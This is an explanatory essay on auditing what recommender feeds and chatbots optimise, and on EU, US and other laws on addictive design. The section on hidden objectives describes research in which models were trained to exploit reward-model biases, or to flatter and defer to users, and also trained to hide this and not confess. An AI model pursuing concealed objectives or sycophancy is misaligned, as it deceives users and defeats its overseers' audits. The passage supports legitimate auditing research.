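An audit can raise a false alarm when the answer should change with what the user says. Her opinion may contain information, as when she says she saw the lorry drive past her house, or she may ask for a restaurant and say she hates fish. The auditor can check for this by attributing the opinion to someone else. If "my neighbour is sure it's deliberate" changes the gap as much as "I'm sure it's deliberate", the effect probably comes from the claim and not from a tendency to please the user.

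An audit can miss a bias if its prompts vary the wrong thing. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained some models to give only positive feedback to users who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and to treat everyone else normally. Pairs of prompts that varied only the user's opinion would not reveal this bias, so auditors also need pairs that vary only who the user claims to be.

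The auditor should then test the finished chatbot on the same pairs, since the reward model is only one influence on it. If the results differ, another part of training must be adding to the bias or counteracting it.

### Looking for an objective that nobody disclosed

Paired prompts test for a bias that the auditor already suspects. Marks and colleagues set up a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) to find out whether auditors could discover an objective they had not been told about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the design. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, by doing whatever those models overrate, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Other teams then investigated the model. They could use behavioural tests, tools for examining the model's internal workings, and analysis of its training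 data.

Three of the four investigating teams found the hidden objective. Their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. Access plausibly made the difference, because a model can be trained not to reveal its objective, but that training doesn't remove the evidence from the data. One failure can't prove this, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky.

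A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and trying to make users emotionally attached. The researchers trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

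An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a fairly generous test. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many text openings for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine or alter a model's internal workings helped on some of the easier models, but none did as well as the best tools that work from the outside.

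The agent's success depended heavily on how the developers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, while the hardest had learned it from example conversations and their training had explicitly penalised confessions. Nobody knows which type real chatbots resemble more.

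At these success rates, an audit that finds nothing is only mildly reassuring. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a chatbot has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would detect such an objective 35.5% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 14%. With a 58% detection rate, the chance falls to about 10%.

Agents also sometimes had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One type of model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Some agents read summaries that described this directly but mistook it for sycophancy. Testing the guess on new conversations should reveal such a mistake. If the enthusiasm grows just as fast when the user says nothing to agree with, the guess is wrong.

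The 2026 experiments are a limited guide to real audits for two reasons. The researchers planted each behaviour with a narrow round of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually. None of the tools gave the agent samples of the training data, the resource that seems to have mattered most in the 2025 game. A stronger agent with access to the data might do considerably better.

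### Comparing the ranking with stated preferences

Once the auditor knows what a system rewards, she can ask users whether they want it. Milli and colleagues did this for Twitter's feed as a whole by asking people which tweets they wanted to see. An auditor who has the weights can test a single disputed weight by asking about pairs of posts whose order depends on it. For the reply weight, she would show people pairs like A and B and ask which post they would rather have in their feed.

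She can then estimate the weights that the users' own choices imply. A simple model is

P(user prefers B to A) = σ(u₁ × difference in like probability + u₂ × difference in reply probability)

where σ is the same function as before, each difference is B's probability minus A's, and u₁ and u₂ are the values that best fit the answers. If u₂/u₁ turned out to be 2, users would put A above B, and Twitter's 2023 ratio of 27 would overvalue replies by a factor of more than 13. If u₂ were negative while u₁ was positive, a high chance of a reply would be a sign that people would rather not see the post.

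The estimate will be unreliable if posts that attract many likes also attract many replies, because the model then can't separate the two. The auditor can detect this by splitting the answers into two random halves and fitting the model to each. If one half gives a ratio of 2 and the other 15, she needs more pairs in which one post has more likes and the other has more replies. She should also repeat the survey with a different question, such as which post people would be glad to have read, because a result that depends on the wording is weak evidence about the weights.

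Users may also agree with an objective that feeds their grievances, which is one reason for the next step.

### Testing predisposed users over time

Two users can get different rankings from identical weights because the system makes different predictions about them. Suppose B is an angry post about the council. The table shows what happens when the predicted chance that the user replies to B changes and everything else about A and B stays the same.

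| Chance of a reply to B | B's score with the 2023 weights (A scores 0.185) | Reply weight at which A overtakes B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.155 | A is ahead at any weight |
| 2% | 0.29 | Below 3 |
| 3% | 0.425 | Below 1.5 |
| 5% | 0.695 | Below 0.75 |

A neighbour with no complaint against the council might be in the top row. The feed would show him A first, so an auditor who tested only people like him would find nothing wrong. Ruth might start in the third row. If she replies to B and the system learns from this, she moves to the bottom row, where putting A first takes a much larger cut in the reply weight. A change that looks effective on a new account may therefore do little for someone who has used the feed for months.

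The auditor should run the ranking separately for users with different histories and follow each group over time. The 2026 version of X's system makes part of this easier. According to X's documentation, a post's predicted reactions depend on the user's history and the post itself, not on competing posts. Someone with access to the model could therefore add one angry reply to a history and measure how much the predictions for other angry posts rise.

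This test tracks only the system's predictions about Ruth, so it can't show how Ruth herself changes. If the predictions for a group keep rising and surveys also show its members' views hardening, the auditor has a reason to run a randomised experiment on the group.

Chatbots also need to be tested over long conversations. In AuditBench, the agent that relied on ordinary conversation detected the habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 attempts. It succeeded in 41 when it could read transcripts from Petri, a tool that tests a model over many turns of conversation. An auditor could adapt the paired prompts by having the user state her opinion once in some conversations and insist on it for 20 turns in others.

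Auditors who test a model on predisposed users should report the results for each group separately. If the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment misbehaved every time with the susceptible 2% of users and never with the rest, the average rate over all users would be only 2%, which an auditor could easily mistake for noise.

### Repeating the audit after every change

To repeat an audit with less work, the auditor needs to know what has changed since the last one. Bekavac and Mayer could find the changes in X's 2025 update by comparing the old and new code, but that method wouldn't reveal a new launch criterion or a new set of raters.

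*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposes a format for recording such changes. Developers keep updating a Reward Report for as long as the system is in use. In it, they describe what they want the system to achieve, how they turned that aim into a reward, whom the system affects, how they evaluate it and which failures they expect. They also state what would prompt a review, and they log each change and the reason for it.

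In a log of changes to the objective, the entry for a cut in the weight on replies might give the old and new values, predict that users will see fewer arguments, and name the measure that would test this. The prediction is the most useful part for an auditor, who can check it later. If OpenAI had kept such a log for its GPT-4o update, the entry on the new thumbs-up signal could have listed flattery as a possible failure and named a test for it. OpenAI might still have launched the update, but the missing test would have been easier to notice.

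A company's report on its own system may be incomplete or too optimistic. It may also omit changes that nobody at the company thinks of as changes. For example, when developers retrain a ranking model on last month's clicks, its predictions shift even though the weights in the objective stay the same.

An auditor can catch many such changes by rescoring a fixed set of posts, user histories and paired prompts after every release. If the scores change and no log entry explains why, the log is incomplete. She should keep part of the set secret, because a company that knows all the test cases can tune its system to pass them. If the system improves on the published cases but not on the secret ones, the company has probably tuned it to the published cases, intentionally or not.

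## What do laws, regulators and courts ask about objectives?

An outsider who wants to audit the objective of a company's system needs either the company's permission or a law that grants a right to inspect it. Few laws grant that right directly. Some require companies to disclose how their systems rank posts, some limit what the systems may do, some let users opt out, and others make companies pay for harm afterwards. Even a strict law may not let anyone see what a system maximises.

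### What the Digital Services Act makes visible

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Its most demanding duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Isola, 2026, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*). Of the articles below, only Article 27 also applies to smaller platforms.

| Article | What it requires | Could an auditor see the objective? |
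|---|---|---|
| 27 | State the main ranking criteria in the terms of service, and why some matter more than others | Only in outline |
| 34 | Assess each year the risks the service creates, including through its recommender | Only if the company discusses it |
| 35 | Reduce those risks, for example by testing and changing algorithms | Not directly |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit and give the auditor all relevant data | Yes, in principle |
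| 38 | Offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling | No |
| 40 | Give regulators data and explain how algorithms work; give approved researchers data on certain risks | Regulators could; researchers might |

Under Article 27, Ruth's social network could truthfully tell her that her feed depends on how likely she is to like, reply to or share a post, and that replies matter most because they show interest. It doesn't have to disclose how much each action counts, so she couldn't tell whether a reply counts as much as two likes or 27. That difference can decide whether an angry post comes first.

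Article 38 lets Ruth leave the personalised feed. A chronological list of posts from the accounts she follows would normally satisfy the article, and so, arguably, would a list of the posts with the most replies from all users. The second list doesn't use a profile of Ruth, but it still optimises engagement. It might show complaints about bins to neighbours who have no grievance with the council. Leaving the feed may also not undo its effects, since in the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm off did not reverse the political shift that switching it on had produced.

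Article 37 formally gives auditors the best view of a platform's systems, but audit firms have relied on the financial-auditing methods that Solarova and colleagues describe. A firm could use them to confirm that the platform's terms list the ranking criteria and that somebody keeps the list up to date. It wouldn't need to ask whether users want replies to count so heavily, because Article 27 doesn't require platforms to give users the ranking they want. The platform also chooses and pays its auditor, though the Act sets rules on independence.

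Regulators can go further. In January 2025, the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and any recent changes to it. It also ordered X to keep its records of later changes until the end of the year. Such documents could show what a weight was and why X changed it, but the public can't read them.

Researchers have to apply for non-public data through a national regulator and show that they need it to study a "systemic risk", such as a threat to elections or public health. Ranking weights could qualify, though a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Even public data has been hard to get. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, X received the first fine under the Act in December 2025, totalling £104m, partly because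 it had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

In their own risk assessments, the companies write little about what their systems optimise. Isola compared the reports that Meta and TikTok published between 2023 and 2025. In its reports for Facebook and Instagram, Meta doesn't treat addictive design as a separate risk because it considers effects on health relevant to every risk. TikTok listed ten risks in 2023, none about excessive use. In 2024, after the Commission had opened an investigation, TikTok added a category covering "online well-being", with measures such as a default limit of 60 minutes a day for minors. Such a limit can reduce the harm from a feed without changing the feed's objective.

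### The cases against TikTok and Meta

In February 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's design breaks the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised" recommender. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok failed to assess how these features could harm users and disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it.

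A company that optimises engagement may count compulsive visits as success. Kuaishou, for example, trained its recommender to bring people back sooner. An auditor who knows that a recommender is trained to encourage frequent visits has good reason to check for compulsive use.

The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. It says TikTok's existing screen-time tools don't seem to work, because users can easily dismiss them. The Commission based its view partly on TikTok's internal data and documents, so its officials may know a good deal about the recommender's objective, but the published summary gives no weights or launch criteria. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The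 maximum fine is 6% of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

The European Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook in July 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists much the same features and says that Meta neither assessed the risks adequately nor dealt with them effectively. Meta disagreed, and a spokesperson quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) said the findings don't accurately reflect the steps the company has taken to protect teenagers.

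According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission thinks that, among other remedies, Meta should make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". It isn't obvious what change to the objective would count. Meta could halve the weight on replies without changing the order of most posts, or replace watch time with return visits, which are also a measure of engagement. To check that the change was real, the Commission would need both sets of weights and Meta's launch criteria.

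Verfassungsblog also calls the legal basis for the Meta finding contestable. The Act doesn't mention addictive design, but Isola argues that its category of risks to physical and mental well-being strongly suggests it covers such design.

A second finding against TikTok relates more closely to preference amplification. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* objected to "rabbit holes", in which the more a user interacts with a type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends. The Commission worries about endless videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image, especially for vulnerable adults and minors. Baumann and colleagues also measured this amplification of content on TikTok. Showing that it harms users would require evidence about the users themselves, since a sad teenager may look for sad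 videos without becoming sadder. The Commission is still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

None of these cases appears to have reached a final decision by the start of December 2026. PPC Land reports that the Meta case began in May 2024 and that the company can still defend itself before the Commission decides.

### Europe's guidelines and proposals

The EU text that comes closest to regulating an objective is the Commission's guidelines on Article 28 of the DSA, which requires platforms to protect minors. The guidelines were published in July 2025 and run to more than 60 pages (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reports that they advise platforms to give children's explicit signals priority over behavioural ones, so that "show me less of this" counts for more than the seconds a child spent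 watching. An auditor with access to the ranking model could test this quite easily by giving it histories in which the two signals conflict, but the guidelines don't provide that access. Members of the European Parliament wanted to go further, and one committee's proposals included a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors (Lewis Silkin, 2025).

Two newer proposals address addictive design by name. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) say in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

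The first is the KIDS Act, from September 2026. It would restrict addictive features and require safeguards for recommenders that profile minors. It also covers chatbots, and National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* says providers would have to take measures to prevent emotional dependency and inappropriate use of memory. The memory rule is also relevant to sycophancy, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that chatbots agreed more when they had a profile of the user.

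The second is the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists four types of feature that adults could switch off:

- autoplay, or other uninterrupted viewing without regular stopping points;
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity;
- rewards for using a service at set times or more often;
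- features that simulate a personal relationship.

The list doesn't include ranking by engagement, so if Ruth switched off all four items, her feed could still put a complaint first because she was likely to reply to it. The last item could matter for chatbots, although a chatbot can agree with everything she says without pretending to be her friend.

The proposal would make enforcement easier in other ways. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains that an authority would not need to prove that a breach of the design rules had distorted anyone's decision. It would only need to show that the off switch was missing, so the system's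 objective would be less relevant.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the off switch leaves too much responsibility with users. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that Social Democrats in the European Parliament want non-personalised recommendations by default, and addictive features only for users who explicitly agree to them. Defaults probably matter a great deal, since about three quarters of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were on the algorithmic feed when it began. The text may well change, because Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

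### State laws on feeds, and Australia's plan

New York and California passed laws on "addictive feeds" for minors in 2024. Both require platforms to get a parent's consent before showing a minor a feed that selects posts using information about the minor or their device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the minor chose to follow.

Neither definition depends on what the feed optimises. A personalised feed tuned for teenagers' well-being would need consent, but a list of the day's most argued-about posts might not if everyone saw the same list. This makes the laws simpler to enforce, because an inspector only has to find out which data the feed uses, but it also means an inspector could confirm full compliance without learning the objective.

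The Australian government plans to let users opt out of algorithmic feeds. As with Article 38 of the DSA, auditors would learn nothing about the feed's objective from the opt-out, and most people may never use it. If the plan becomes law, regulators could still ask platforms how many people opt out and whether they come back, which would be some evidence about what users want.

### Dependence on chatbots

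California's law on companion chatbots has been in force since January 2026. An early version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use it more, but legislators removed this rule about objectives. The final law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York has a similar law on disclosure and suicide risk. An auditor could check all of these duties by reading conversations and procedures, without examining a reward model.

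In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services that prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Rules on these services came into force in July 2026, but their wording may differ from the draft, so citing this clause as current law would require checking the adopted text.

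A ban on a design goal is also hard to enforce, because a company is unlikely to write "make users dependent" in a planning document, and its launch tests can select for dependence without anyone intending it. An inspector would need to see the training rewards and the records of rejected launches as well as the stated goals.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts usually consider objectives only after someone claims to have been harmed. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harm to K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. It found that both companies had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms and had failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded $3 million in compensation, assigning 70% of the responsibility to Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would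 appeal.

The plaintiff's lawyers focused on design because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. They argued that features such as infinite scroll had harmed her regardless of the posts' content. The jury did not have to decide what the ranking algorithms maximised. Its verdict shows that these jurors thought the companies were careless, but it doesn't bind the juries that will hear the many similar claims.

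Lawsuits can still reveal more about an objective than most regulations, because lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. At the trial, they asked Mark Zuckerberg about internal targets for the time people spend on Instagram, and he testified that the company had moved away from such targets. An auditor would want to compare that answer with recent launch decisions. However, courts often keep documents confidential, and the evidence that becomes public depends on what helps one side win.

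### Objections and replies

American companies argue that ranking is speech, so a law that restricts it or forces them to describe it may violate the First Amendment. Courts have partly agreed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated platforms as engaging in protected expression when they curate feeds using their own content standards. That year, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring platforms to report how they moderate categories such as hate speech.

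But the majority in *Moody* expressly left open the case of feeds that respond only to how users behave, which is partly a question about objectives. Weights that a company chose because it thinks conversation is valuable look much more like an editor's judgement than weights it kept because they raised watch time. A company that claims First Amendment protection may therefore have to explain its objective in court. Calling recommendations speech can also put a company's Section 230 protection at risk. In 2024, another appeals court ruled that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them.

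Trade secrecy is a better reason not to publish an objective than to withhold it from an inspector. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. Regulators could treat ranking weights the same way, but the public would have to trust an inspector whose evidence it can't check.

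Companies also say that people will game any weights they disclose. Twitter gave this reason for withholding code in 2023. The argument is reasonable for a spam classifier but weaker for the weights on likes and replies, because publishers can learn what a feed rewards by watching their own posts. Political parties turned to outrage on Facebook years before the press published the platform's weights. If disclosing the weights would lead to many more angry posts, the weights are probably already encouraging some.

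The objection about evidence is harder to answer. Isola says that "addictive design" still lacks a precise definition, and *Addictive online design* (2026), from the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, covers gaps and debates in the research. Some people use an app for hours because they like it, so heavy use alone doesn't prove addiction.

The usual reply is that the DSA doesn't require proof of addiction. A platform has to assess serious risks and take reasonable steps against them, so it can break the law by ignoring warning signs even if scientists later find that the harm is small. That justifies demanding a proper assessment more strongly than it justifies demanding a particular redesign. The Commission could ask TikTok or Meta to test a less engagement-oriented feed on randomly chosen adults, publish the results and tell the auditors how the weights changed. Article 35 already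 lists testing algorithms as one way to reduce risk.

Such a test should measure more than compulsive use. The Commission's findings on addictive design concern health and self-control. A feed could satisfy the Commission on both and still make Ruth angrier at her council during the 20 minutes a day she spends on it. Article 34 also covers risks to civic debate and elections, so regulators could ask platforms to assess whether their objectives strengthen political grievances.
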